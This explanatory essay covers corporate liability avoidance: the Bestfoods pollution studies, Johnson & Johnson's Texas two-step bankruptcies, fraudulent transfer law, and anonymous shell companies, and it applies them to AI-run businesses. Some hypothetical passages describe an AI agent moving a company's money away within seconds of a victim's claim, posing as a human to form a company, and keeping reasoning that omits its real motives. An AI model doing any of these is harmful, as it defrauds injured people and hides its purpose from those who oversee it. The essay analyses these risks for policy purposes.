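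The plants were doing less to prevent pollution. Production and employment barely changed, so higher output apparently does not explain the increase in pollution. The EPA's data record whether a plant took a preventive step, not how much it spent. Preventive changes to equipment and production processes became 15% to 35% less frequent, depending on the statistical model, though from a low base of about 5% of the reports. The frequency of cheaper steps, such as better record keeping, did not change. Akey and Appel also found that companies with many plants in the seven circuits gained roughly 1% in share value around the Supreme Court hearing, relative to less exposed companies. They found no such gain around the decision itself, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result.

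This is a much better design than counting small firms, but it has weaknesses. The ruling also affected the comparison plants. Their parent companies had previously faced liability only through veil piercing, but could now be liable as operators too, so part of the measured difference may come from those parents becoming more careful. Before 1998, plants in the seven circuits were also more likely to modify their processes (7.7% of reports against 6.1%). Stricter liability may have caused this, but the two groups were still not quite alike. There are only eleven circuits, so a local event in one or two of them could strongly affect the results, although the emissions result held when Akey and Appel removed each circuit in turn.

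### A dispute about logarithms

The most serious challenge concerns Akey and Appel's use of logarithms. About 88% of the reports show no ground pollution and a few show millions of pounds, so they added one to each figure and took the logarithm. On that scale, a plant that goes from zero to 100 pounds rises by 4.6, while one that goes from one million pounds to two million rises by only 0.7, although it has added ten thousand times as much pollution.

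Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, argue that this method can get even the direction of an effect wrong, because a change in the spread of the figures can show up as a change in their average. They reran one of Akey and Appel's regressions on the original data and reproduced the result exactly, a coefficient of 0.047, or an increase of about 5%. When they instead used Poisson regression, which models the average number of pounds directly, the coefficient was −0.050, a fall of about 5%.

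The new estimate is too imprecise to establish a reversal. Its standard error is 0.138, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, including the original 5% to 9%. Cohn and colleagues also tested only the simplest of Akey and Appel's models, without the comparisons inside each parent. Poisson regression is also not always the right replacement. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, tried a range of methods on data about patents, corporate defaults and real estate, and found that the best one varied a good deal between datasets. Still, the general worry is well founded. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers that rely on transformations of this kind. After modest changes, between 14% and 37% of the estimates behind the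 papers' main claims gained or lost statistical significance.

The finding about prevention is more reliable because it depends only on whether a plant took a preventive step, so it needs no logarithm. The same is true of the finding that plants with public parents became about three percentage points more likely to report some ground pollution. So there is fairly good evidence that parents let their subsidiaries take less care once the law gave the parents more protection. It is much less certain how many extra pounds of waste went into the ground.

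Evidence from a change that strengthened liability supports the same conclusion. In 2008, a court decision involving Apex Oil made it harder for some companies to shed cleanup duties in bankruptcy, which left their lenders with more to lose. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that loans became more expensive for these companies and that those near bankruptcy polluted less.

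A firm with plenty of money can still be careless. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, describe how DuPont, a large and respected company, emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. They argue that lawsuits, regulators and concern for its reputation all failed to stop it.

### Could firms escape liability altogether?

The plants in these studies responded to a partial change in the rules. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki predicted a far more drastic change, in which American businesses would routinely make themselves judgment-proof. White's *Corporate judgment proofing* recounts LoPucki's comparison of these businesses to poker players who put no chips in the pot. Businesses can pledge their property to lenders, sell their future income for cash, or move assets abroad. They can also split in two, so that one company owns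 the trucks and leases them to another, which employs the drivers and owns nothing. Only the second company is likely to be sued after a crash.

According to Schwarcz's summary of the exchange in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, LoPucki thought this was spreading because computers had made it cheap to keep separate records for each company, and White replied that the data showed no growth in the use of such techniques. As his title indicates, Schwarcz thinks judgment proofing is inherently irrational. One reason to agree is that a company that sells its future income gets cash in return, so victims are worse off only if the owners then take the cash out.

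LoPucki stood by the thesis and answered that the problem lay in the structure of the liability system, not in any one rule. If lawmakers abolished limited liability, firms could pledge everything to secured lenders, and if lawmakers put victims ahead of those lenders, firms could lease their property instead of owning it. Closing off a route can also do harm. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) models an entrepreneur who borrows too much against the firm's assets to keep them from victims. In the model, giving victims priority over the lenders stops the excessive borrowing but weakens the entrepreneur's incentive to take care, and making the lenders liable weakens it further. Che and Spier prefer a compromise that gives lenders priority only up to a limit.

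White had the stronger argument about the 1990s, since liability plainly did not die. But the lack of growth in the published figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group normally publishes one set of accounts for all its companies. Those accounts can show a healthy business even if the company that employs the drivers has no assets.

AI also changes the costs in LoPucki's argument, because an agent can keep separate books for a hundred companies almost as easily as for one. A developer could put its model and computers in one company and let a second company, with very little money, run the agents and sign the customer contracts. The second company would pay most of its income to the first in licence fees, leaving little to compensate anyone its agents harmed.

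### Sending the bill to the shareholders

In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable for a company's unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holdings. Most of these subsidiaries would then be useless for avoiding liability. Easterbrook and Fischel had worried that unlimited liability would force investors to monitor each other's wealth, but under this proposal they would not need to, because no shareholder would owe more if another could not pay.

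Collecting the money from shareholders would be difficult. If a company left its victims $9 million short and 100,000 people held equal stakes in it, each would owe $90, too little to justify a lawsuit. Hansmann and Kraakman thought a routine billing procedure could keep the cost of collection tolerable. To stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling when bad news arrived, they proposed billing whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first learned that claims were likely, whichever came first. Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor, objected in 1992 that courts in one state often have no jurisdiction over a shareholder who lives in another and has done nothing except own stock.

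Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, made a different objection in the same year, based on how capital markets work. Shares in a dangerous company would be worth more to investors from whom victims cannot collect, such as a fund in a country that ignores American judgments. Such investors would outbid everyone else and end up owning the dangerous companies, and victims would be no better off despite all the trading. How much this matters depends on how many such investors there are and how much risk they are willing to concentrate in a few companies, which is hard to know in advance.

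Others doubt that markets need the present rule. *Private Equity's Abuse of Limited Liability* (2019) calls it a relic of the undeveloped financial markets of the late nineteenth century, and a subsidy to investors at the expense of tort victims, tax authorities and small businesses.

Most of these objections are much weaker when a company has a single owner, whether a parent company or a person using an AI agent to run the business, because the victim can pursue one defendant for the whole shortfall. Grundfest's point still partly applies, since that owner could transfer the shares to a shell company abroad before anything went wrong.

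### Would principals supervise their agents less?

*Bestfoods* makes a parent liable for getting involved with the dangerous work, which gives it a reason to stay away. A variation on the earlier example shows when this matters. A subsidiary with $4 million has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. Its parent could supervise the work closely for $30,000 a year, which would cut the chance to 0.2%. The parent's expected yearly cost, counting what it would lose through the subsidiary, depends on the rule:

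| When the parent must pay the whole $10 million | Cost if it stays away | Cost if it supervises | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $40,000 | $38,000 | Supervises |
| Only if it supervised closely | $40,000 | $50,000 | Stays away |
| Always | $100,000 | $50,000 | Supervises |

With these numbers, the middle rule is worse for safety than no parent liability. If the subsidiary had only $1 million, the parent would stay away under the first rule as well, and would get involved only under the last.

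The evidence from 1998 doesn't help much in judging how strong this effect is in practice. The three circuits that had looked at the power to control were close to the bottom row of the table, because a parent was liable whether or not it intervened. The four that had looked at actual control were closer to the middle row. If parents mainly cared about the penalty for supervising, the ruling should have affected the two groups differently, but Akey and Appel found similar increases in both. This suggests parents responded mostly to how much money they stood to lose, but the estimates use the disputed logarithms, and nobody measured supervision directly.

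The worry is greater for AI agents, because *Bestfoods* protects the less useful kind of supervision. The owner of an AI-run shop could set a budget, tell the agent not to sell unsafe goods and read a monthly report, all of which look like ordinary oversight. But an agent can order a thousand faulty heaters within minutes, long before the report arrives. It would help to have a person check the supplier's safety certificate and approve or block the order. Under a rule modelled on *Bestfoods*, however, an owner who employs that person looks like an operator, and may be worse off for having added the check if it misses the fault.

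It is also unclear which company an AI agent acts for. Courts presume that a shared director acts for the subsidiary while doing its business. If a parent's own agent runs the subsidiary's plant and holds no position there, it resembles Williams, and the parent could be an operator even though none of its employees went near the waste. To avoid this, a well-advised parent would have the subsidiary license the agent in the subsidiary's name. The model and instructions might stay the same, so a court trying to determine who really operated the plant would do better to ask who could change the agent's instructions than who licensed it.

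## Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiary: separating assets from claims after the harm

William Carlton had split his taxi fleet among ten companies before one of the cabs hit John Walkovszky. An owner can also wait until people have been hurt and then separate the business from their claims. This is legally riskier, because the victims are already creditors and can ask a court to undo a transfer that puts property out of their reach. Facing tens of thousands of cancer claims, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried a version of this three times between 2021 and 2024, and courts dismissed all three cases.

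### How the two-step works

Texas law lets a company divide into two or more new ones and choose which of them gets each asset and each debt. In the "Texas two-step", one new company takes the business and the other takes the legal claims, so the asset partitioning happens after the harm. The company with the claims then files for bankruptcy, while the business continues outside bankruptcy.

A bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and a judge may extend the halt to its parent. In asbestos cases, if 75% of the claimants who vote accept a plan, the judge can also send every claim to a trust with fixed funding. This binds even people who voted no or have not fallen ill yet, whereas an ordinary settlement binds only those who sign it.

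J&J began selling talc baby powder in 1894. Women with ovarian cancer allege that the powder contained asbestos and made them ill, and J&J denies both. *In re Red River Talc LLC* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes what followed. J&J's consumer subsidiary was spending $10 million to $20 million a month on its defence and had paid $3.5 billion in indemnity costs. In 2021 it split into two companies. One kept most of the property and went on selling consumer products. The other, LTL Management, took on the talc claims and had no real business. Under a funding agreement, J&J and the new consumer company promised to pay for LTL's bankruptcy and a trust for claimants, up to the consumer company's value, which Reorg (2023), a financial news service, put at $61.5 billion. LTL filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

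### Why the promised money defeated the filing

A bankruptcy judge in New Jersey let the case go ahead, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ordered its dismissal in January 2023. The court's amended opinion, *In re LTL Management LLC* (2023), held that Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy law for reorganisations, is only for entities in financial distress. LTL was "highly solvent". Its lawyer had said on the first day of the case that $2 billion was more than it could reasonably owe, and it could draw about thirty times that much under the agreement, which the judges called "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract". It also had no duty to repay what it drew, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *The Music Stops on the Texas Two Step* (2023).

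J&J had good reason to promise so much, because if LTL had received the claims and no money, the claimants would have had a strong case for undoing the division as a transfer meant to cheat them. J&J answered that objection with the promise, but this also left LTL able to pay its debts.

J&J then reduced its backing for LTL. Within hours of the dismissal in April 2023, LTL replaced the old agreement with one backed only by its direct parent, which was worth about $30 billion. LTL's chief legal officer admitted that the purpose was to "resolve the concerns" behind the first dismissal, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2024) took to mean putting LTL in financial distress. LTL filed for bankruptcy again the same day and offered a trust worth about $8.9 billion in present value for all talc claims. The New Jersey judge dismissed that case in July 2023 because LTL, with access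 to $30 billion, was still not in distress, and the appeals court agreed a year later.

### The third plan

For its third bankruptcy attempt, J&J chose Texas and asked claimants to vote on a plan before any filing. The first version of the plan covered only ovarian and other gynaecological cancers. It offered about $8 billion over 25 years, worth $6.45 billion in present value, to more than 90,000 existing claimants and everyone who fell ill later. J&J told claimants that it would divide the company again and file only if 75% accepted.

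The first count, in August 2024, showed about 70% support. A single law firm had cast more than 11,000 votes against. Ten days later, while J&J's lawyer was still negotiating for more votes, the company began another division. It put these claims in a new company, Red River Talc, and the claims for mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, in another, Pecos River Talc. Allen Smith, a lawyer who shared those 11,000 clients, changed sides after J&J agreed to add $1 billion to the trust. By the time Red River filed, it reported 83% support, and the offer had grown to about $9 billion.

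Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on 31 March 2025 and dismissed the case. Law firms had voted tens of thousands of claims without hearing from their clients or having authority to vote for them, and thousands of claimants had too little time to vote. The plan would also have released claims against hundreds of retailers and Kenvue, the company that now holds J&J's former consumer business, without the claimants' consent. The Supreme Court had ruled out most such releases in its 2024 decision on the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. According to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025), Lopez refused to make an exception for plans that pay claimants in full. He also wrote that there was "no real company or jobs to save here."

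J&J did not appeal. It returned to the ordinary courts and cancelled about $7 billion of the money it had set aside. Pending suits rose from about 62,830 in December 2024 to 73,570 in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Talc Cancer Suits Rise 17% After Failed Settlement Push* (2025). In October 2025 a California jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family. But in July 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered about 67,000 claimants to explain by 19 November why she should not dismiss their claims, according to Verus' *J&J Reaches $5.5 Billion Settlement* (2026). She doubted that they could prove talc had caused any particular woman's cancer.

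Five days later, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement outside bankruptcy, provided that at least 95% of the remaining claims are included. Other talc cases continue. A Massachusetts jury has since found that J&J caused a former talc user's mesothelioma, but not the user's death, and owes $1.9 million, according to Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*.

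### Were claimants better off in bankruptcy?

J&J's best argument was that trials would take too long. Courts were hearing about ten a year. At one claimant per trial, 90,000 claims would take 9,000 years, and even with large group trials many women would die waiting. Some died during the Red River case. Trials also produce very uneven results. Johnson & Johnson said in 2025 that it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cases tried in eleven years, so one family might receive hundreds of millions while most received nothing. A trust could pay similar amounts for similar claims and reserve money for women diagnosed later. Red River claimed that its plan would pay twice what claimants could ever get from the courts. Smith called it the "most realistic option" for timely payment, according to Claims Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Adds $1.1B to Proposed Talc Settlement* (2024).

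The claimants who opposed the plan answered that J&J could pay its debts and was using bankruptcy rules meant for companies that could not. They pointed out that mass litigation also usually ends in settlement, so nobody had to choose between bankruptcy and 9,000 years of trials. J&J's own filings had caused some of the delay, since they halted the litigation for more than three years.

| | Red River plan, final offer | Settlement of July 2026 |
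|---|---|---|
| Money | About $9 billion | About $5.5 billion, with no cap |
| Who shares it | More than 90,000 claimants, plus future ones | About 76,000 existing claimants |
| Time to pay | More than a decade | 18 months |
| Who is bound | Everyone, if 75% of voters accept | Those who join, if 95% do |

The plan would have paid an average of about $100,000 per existing claim and the settlement about $72,000, but the plan's figure is too high because future claimants would have shared the money. Chris Seeger, a lawyer who negotiated the settlement, told Insurance Journal in *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026) that excluding future claimants left more money for current plaintiffs. He thinks the total could reach $7 billion or more. Women diagnosed later can still sue J&J, but the settlement includes no fund for them.

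The settlement showed that J&J could make a deal without a bankruptcy, as the opponents had argued. It is less useful for judging whether they were right to refuse the money, because the July order had badly weakened their position and nobody knows what J&J would have offered in 2022 if the trials had continued.

### When a court can undo a transfer

The law behind the claimants' threat to undo the division goes back to an English statute of 1571, which voided transfers made to "delay, hinder or defraud" creditors. Most American states now have some version of the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or the model law it replaced. Under these laws, a person with an injury claim counts as a creditor even before suing.

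A creditor can attack a transfer in two main ways. One is to prove that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Debtors rarely admit this, so courts infer intent from circumstances known as "badges of fraud". Typical badges are a transfer to a relative or an affiliated company, secrecy, a lawsuit filed or threatened just before the transfer, and a debtor who keeps control of the property afterwards.

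The other way requires no proof of intent. The creditor must show that the debtor gave up property for less than reasonably equivalent value, and that it was insolvent at the time or became so as a result. Suppose a company owns $10 million of property, owes $15 million to people it has injured, and sells an $8 million warehouse to its owner's other company for $1 million. A court can cancel the sale or order the buyer to pay the missing $7 million. Instead of insolvency, the creditor can show that the transfer left the company with unreasonably small assets for its business. Creditors whose claims arise later can use this version too. A buyer who acted in good faith and paid a fair price is protected.

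A creditor usually has four years from a transfer to challenge it. If the transfer was meant to keep property from creditors, the creditor has until a year after they could reasonably have discovered it, if that is later. In a bankruptcy, the trustee (the person who collects the debtor's property for creditors) can go back two years under federal law, or further by using state law. These limits give most lenders enough time but, like the deadlines for suing a closed company's former shareholders, they are far too short for an illness that takes decades to appear.

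The Texas division statute provides that property passes to the successors without any "transfer" having occurred, so a company could argue that there is nothing to undo. The argument looks weak, since voidable transfer laws define a transfer as almost any way of parting with an asset, and the Texas code elsewhere preserves creditors' existing rights. The Third Circuit did not have to decide this question. In May 2024, well within four years, a group of plaintiffs sued J&J, LTL's successor and several of their officers and directors, alleging that the 2021 division and the separation of Kenvue were fraudulent transfers. J&J then assigned liability for that lawsuit to Red River, and the plan would have released it.

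### Closing one company and opening another

The owner of a small firm can separate assets from claims more cheaply by letting the old company fail with its debts unpaid and starting another with the same equipment, staff and customers. The British and Australians call these phoenix companies, and American transport regulators call them chameleon carriers. In June 2008 regulators ordered a Texas bus operator, Angel Tours, to stop operating. Its owner carried on as Iguala BusMex, and in August one of the buses crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that 18% of new carriers with signs of being chameleons had been in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new carriers.

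American courts can make the new company pay the old one's debts if it is a "mere continuation", which they judge mainly by whether the owners and managers are the same. In Britain, a director of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation generally may not run another with the same or a similar name for five years, and one who does becomes personally liable for the new company's debts. The British rule works when customers are loyal to a name, but it would matter much less to an online shop that customers find through a price comparison and that an agent could rename every week.

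### When an agent can move the money

Suppose the company behind the shop with the faulty heaters now has $80,000, and at nine in the morning a lawyer emails a claim for the burnt house. The agent reads the email and moves the money to another of the owner's companies within minutes. A person with a banking app could do this as quickly, but an agent watches constantly, and each further step costs almost nothing. Opening an account is still slower than using one, because banks check who their customers are. The big American banks' refusal to let outside agents move money is also an obstacle, but an agent can still use a payment account built for the purpose.

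If the money has passed through twenty companies, a court can still order any of them to return what it received, because none of them paid a fair price in good faith. But the victim has to trace the money to each company, which may mean a separate demand for records from every bank involved, some of them abroad.

English courts can issue a freezing order over a defendant's assets before trial if the claim is well arguable and there is a real risk that the assets will disappear. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts cannot freeze assets before judgment merely to protect an ordinary claim for damages. State procedures vary. A court can freeze property that a creditor is already trying to recover as a voidable transfer, but by then the first transfer has happened. Even an emergency application takes hours, so a freezing order is mostly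 useful against later transfers. It works best when the victim serves it on the bank or payment company instead of the agent's owner.

Intent might be easier to prove when an AI agent makes the payments. LTL's chief legal officer admitted the reason for the smaller funding agreement under questioning, but few victims can hope for that. An agent's log might show the lawyer's email arriving at 9:00:00, the agent's note that a claim had come in, and the payment at 9:00:04. That would be excellent evidence of timing but weaker evidence of purpose, since an agent's written reasoning may leave out what led to its choice. It is also unclear whose purpose counts if the owner only said "protect our cash". A careful owner would avoid the problem by telling the agent, long before any accident, to send everything above $1,000 to the parent each night, so that no payment would look like a response to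 a claim. The victim would then do better to argue that, whatever the intent, the nightly payments left the company with too little money for a business that sells heaters.

The bigger difficulty is what it costs to argue anything. Say it costs the victim $15,000 in legal work to trace the money through each company in the chain, and the chance of recovering the $80,000 at the end is 60%. The claim is then worth $48,000. Three companies cost $45,000 to get through, so the lawyer might just take the case. A fourth brings the bill to $60,000, and the case is no longer worth bringing. If each company costs $100 to register, the owner has bought that result for $400. (All these figures are invented.)

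J&J's opponents did not have this problem, because $15,000 of legal work spread over 90,000 claimants comes to 17 cents each, and the defendant could pay. A bankruptcy trustee can pool costs the same way for a small company's creditors, so bankruptcy would help the owner of the burnt house. But creditors can force a company into bankruptcy only with debts that are not genuinely in dispute, and an injury claim is usually in dispute until the victim wins it.

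## Anonymous shell companies: when the owner cannot be found

J&J's claimants always knew who had the money. An anonymous shell company may also have a rich owner, but outsiders can't tell who it is. A victim can still sue the company and take whatever it holds. But the victim can't pierce the veil and reach the owner without knowing who the owner is, and a prosecutor needs a name too.

In Shavell's model, being hard to find has the same effect as being poor. The earlier firm can spend $300,000 to cut its yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 10% to 2%. Suppose it is an empty shell whose owner has $10 million elsewhere, and that courts would make the owner pay in full, but only if victims can identify the owner. Under strict liability, if victims always can, care saves the owner an average of $800,000 a year. If they can after only one accident in three, it saves about $267,000, which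 is less than the $300,000 it costs. The owner breaks even if victims succeed after 37.5% of accidents, just as a firm that everyone could find would break even with assets of $3.75 million.

The usual legal remedy is to require companies, or the firms that set them up, to identify each company's beneficial owner. This is the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name appears in its papers.

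### Shopping for a company by email

Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding shares in another business. Buyers often get them from corporate service providers, firms that file the papers and can deliver a company within days for as little as a few hundred dollars. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets rules against money laundering. These standards require that the authorities be able to find out who owns a company. In practice, that depends heavily on whether the provider asks the customer for identification.

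Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in an experiment described in their 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. The consultants wanted limited liability, lower taxes and confidentiality, and nearly all asked which identity documents the provider needed. Other details varied at random. In the basic version, the consultant lived in a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he worked on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. A third version, meant to suggest terrorist financing, came from a citizen of a country such as Yemen who advised Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails offered extra money for confidentiality or reminded the provider of the rules.

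Of all the replies, 48% offered a company without asking for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport or similar photo ID, and 22% required no identification at all. One provider told a supposed terrorist financier that it could form his company anonymously "for an extra $25". The table covers the international sample, which included only a few American firms, and its percentages are shares of all emails sent, not of replies.

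| Customer | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk consultant | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

Of the providers that answered the consultant who looked corrupt, 33% demanded certified papers, against 34% of those that answered the low-risk consultant, so the warning signs seem to have made almost no difference to what providers demanded. Findley and colleagues concluded that providers were less likely to demand certified papers from the corrupt-looking consultant, but that was because the warning signs kept some providers from replying to him at all. A customer who gets no reply can write to another firm. Most of the silence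 had nothing to do with risk, since 91% of the international firms that never replied also ignored a harmless email asking whether they were still in business.

The biggest surprise was that providers in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. On average, a customer had to write to 25 providers in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in the rich countries of the OECD. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied offered a company without asking for ID, and only ten of 1,722 providers asked for certified papers. In a journal article covering 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) reported the same weakness in OECD countries.

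*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) links the tax havens' good results to laws the havens had tightened, probably under foreign pressure. The United States did not license its providers, so an American firm that asked for no identification violated an international standard but usually no American law. Still, a score for each jurisdiction's rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how its providers behaved. FATF's own ratings were a worse guide, and Sharman (2014) found almost no match between them and actual compliance.

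A second round in 2020 and 2021 showed no improvement after a decade of new laws. The share of emails that drew an offer that required no ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a request for certified papers fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

Nobody bought a company in the experiment, so some of the lax providers might have asked for a passport later. More importantly, the experiment may have overstated how well the strict providers identify owners. A provider passed by asking for certified papers, but the experiment could not measure whose papers a real customer would send, and a paid stand-in with a genuine passport could satisfy even the strictest firm in Jersey.

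### How an owner disappears from the records

Suppose the owner of the heater shop wants to hide. The shop's company belongs to a second company in another country, which belongs to a third company somewhere else. The third company's only shareholder and director is a nominee, a man who lends his name for a yearly fee. In a private contract, he promises to hold the shares for the real owner and sign whatever she sends him.

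Traditional company registers record only the legal owner, so all three entries are accurate but none mentions her. To identify her, the customer whose house burned down would need a copy of the private contract, which may be in the office of a provider outside the jurisdiction of the customer's courts. The provider may not know her name either. One firm told Findley and colleagues that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

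Registers of beneficial owners are meant to bypass the chain by requiring the shop's company to declare the human at the end of it. They are reliable only if the declarations are true. In 2022, Findley and colleagues pointed out that Britain's register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX, because nobody verified the entries. Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks in November 2025. These should stop made-up names but not nominees, who are real people standing in for the owner.

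Owners can also divide a company's shares so that nobody counts as its owner on a register. Registers often set the threshold at about 25% of the shares, so five relatives who each hold a fifth may all go unlisted unless one of them controls the company in some other way. Two companies can also own each other, which ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) describes as a long-standing risk.

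### The American register and the European ones

Congress tried to end anonymous ownership with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. From 2024, about 32 million companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The database was for investigators, not the public, so the customer with the burnt house could not have searched it.

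FinCEN had estimated that the first reports would cost $21.7 billion in labour, or roughly $680 per company. Court orders delayed the deadline, and then the administration changed. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered there still had to report their owners, except American ones. Bisanz and colleagues report that this left about 20,000 companies that had to report.

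The Treasury argued that most small businesses are honest and that reports from domestic companies "would not be highly useful" to investigators. The first point is true but weak, because investigators want the register for the dishonest ones. A better argument is that criminals would lie on the form, as some evidently did in Britain. But lying on it was a federal crime, which could give prosecutors a charge when they could prove nothing else.

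On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury made the exemption permanent. It also announced, in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. An appeals court upheld the Act itself in December 2025, according to Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it in October 2026, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026).

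Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to cancel the exemption and stop the deletion. They say the exemption frees 99.9% of businesses from the law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL LEADS LAWSUIT AGAINST TRUMP ADMINISTRATION RULE* (2026). Delaware and Nevada are among the plaintiffs, although their providers were among the most willing in the experiment to sell an untraceable company. The exemption stands for now, and it was unclear after the states sued whether FinCEN had already begun deleting data, as Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes. New York has its own disclosure law for limited liability companies, but Pillsbury (2026) describes its scope as narrower than first intended.

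The European Union went further with a 2018 directive that opened national registers of beneficial owners to the general public. In Luxembourg, a firm called Sovim and the owner of a property company each asked the register to keep ownership details private, and it refused. Their cases led the Court of Justice of the European Union to strike down general public access in November 2022. The court explained in *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022) that the intrusion on owners' rights was neither proportionate nor limited to what was strictly necessary. The registers continued, and a 2024 directive gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering.

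Europe still collects owners' names but limits who may see them, while the United States no longer collects most of them. This makes a big difference to a tax investigator but less to an injured customer, who in either place may need a court or an official to get the name.

### Hiring a human sponsor

An owner can get around any of these rules by paying someone else to be named on the form. One American provider in the experiment told a supposed terrorist financier that a working Florida company would need "someone here to put their name on it". He would not consider doing that for less than $5,000 a month.

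The same trade would probably develop if the law required every AI-run company to name a human sponsor. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, proposes such a requirement in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists. Knobel imagines an agent told to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the design by selling it, and poses as a human to form a company. Knobel's proposal would require at least one human, preferably a resident of the country, to appear in person and accept liability if nobody else is involved. A professional who risks losing a licence could confirm that the human exists. The check would also apply whenever a company changed hands, because an agent could otherwise buy an existing one.

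Requiring people to appear in person would defeat forged passports and AI-generated video, but it would not stop the agent from hiring a nominee, which Knobel acknowledges it could do remotely. Making the nominee liable helps only if the nominee has money. Suppose an AI-run company with no assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and its nominee must pay the damages. A nominee with $10 million would want at least $100,000 a year to take that risk. A nominee with $5,000 can lose no more than that, so the risk costs him $50 a year on average. He might agree for a few hundred dollars, so owners will hire him. He could also act for a thousand companies, because his total loss would still be capped at $5,000.

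Prison would frighten a poor sponsor more than damages would, but it is hard to justify jailing someone over an agent he neither instructed nor understood. A registry of AI agents would have the same weakness if it recorded only a sponsor's name.

Testing what the sponsor can do would be more useful. An official could ask him to pause the agent, change its instructions or withdraw some money on the spot. A nominee who has to phone somebody for the password would fail. But a careful owner would give the nominee a working password and keep another, so the test would mostly catch careless owners.

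Bills may be better evidence of who owns an agent, because somebody has to pay for the computing it uses. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the developer or cloud company has a customer account that may lead to the owner. There is no such account if the owner runs a downloaded model on their own computer. LoPucki has also argued that software could control a company with no human behind it, in which case there may be no owner to find.

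### What a bank checks

American banks must still collect information about a company's beneficial owners when it opens an account, as Bisanz and colleagues note, although FinCEN has to revise that rule too. The company must also name one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. An AI agent cannot be that individual, so an AI-run company has to name a human, but a nominee with a valid passport is enough.

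These checks identify the customer. The rule has no separate category for accounts operated by software, so the bank may learn nothing about the agent when the account opens. The big banks refuse to let outside agents move money, which limits what an agent can do with such an account but does not help identify who is behind a company.

Knobel is more worried about agents that open accounts by posing as humans with invented names and fabricated passport images. The EU has promised guidelines on remote customer checks by 2027, but banks may not apply them well. Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent about 13,000 emails seeking bank accounts for shell companies, and ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that banks were still accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime. In 2019, FATF's executive secretary,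 David Lewis, put the failure rate of banks' preventive measures at 100%.

Once a shell company starts using its bank account, the bank can see where the money goes, which ownership registers don't show. If the named owner gets $200 a month and the rest of the profit goes to an account in another name, the bank has good reason to doubt that the named owner is the real one. The real owner could disguise those payments as licence fees or loan repayments to another shell, and the bank would then have to find out who owns that one.

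## Oil tankers and oil wells: proof of funds before the activity begins

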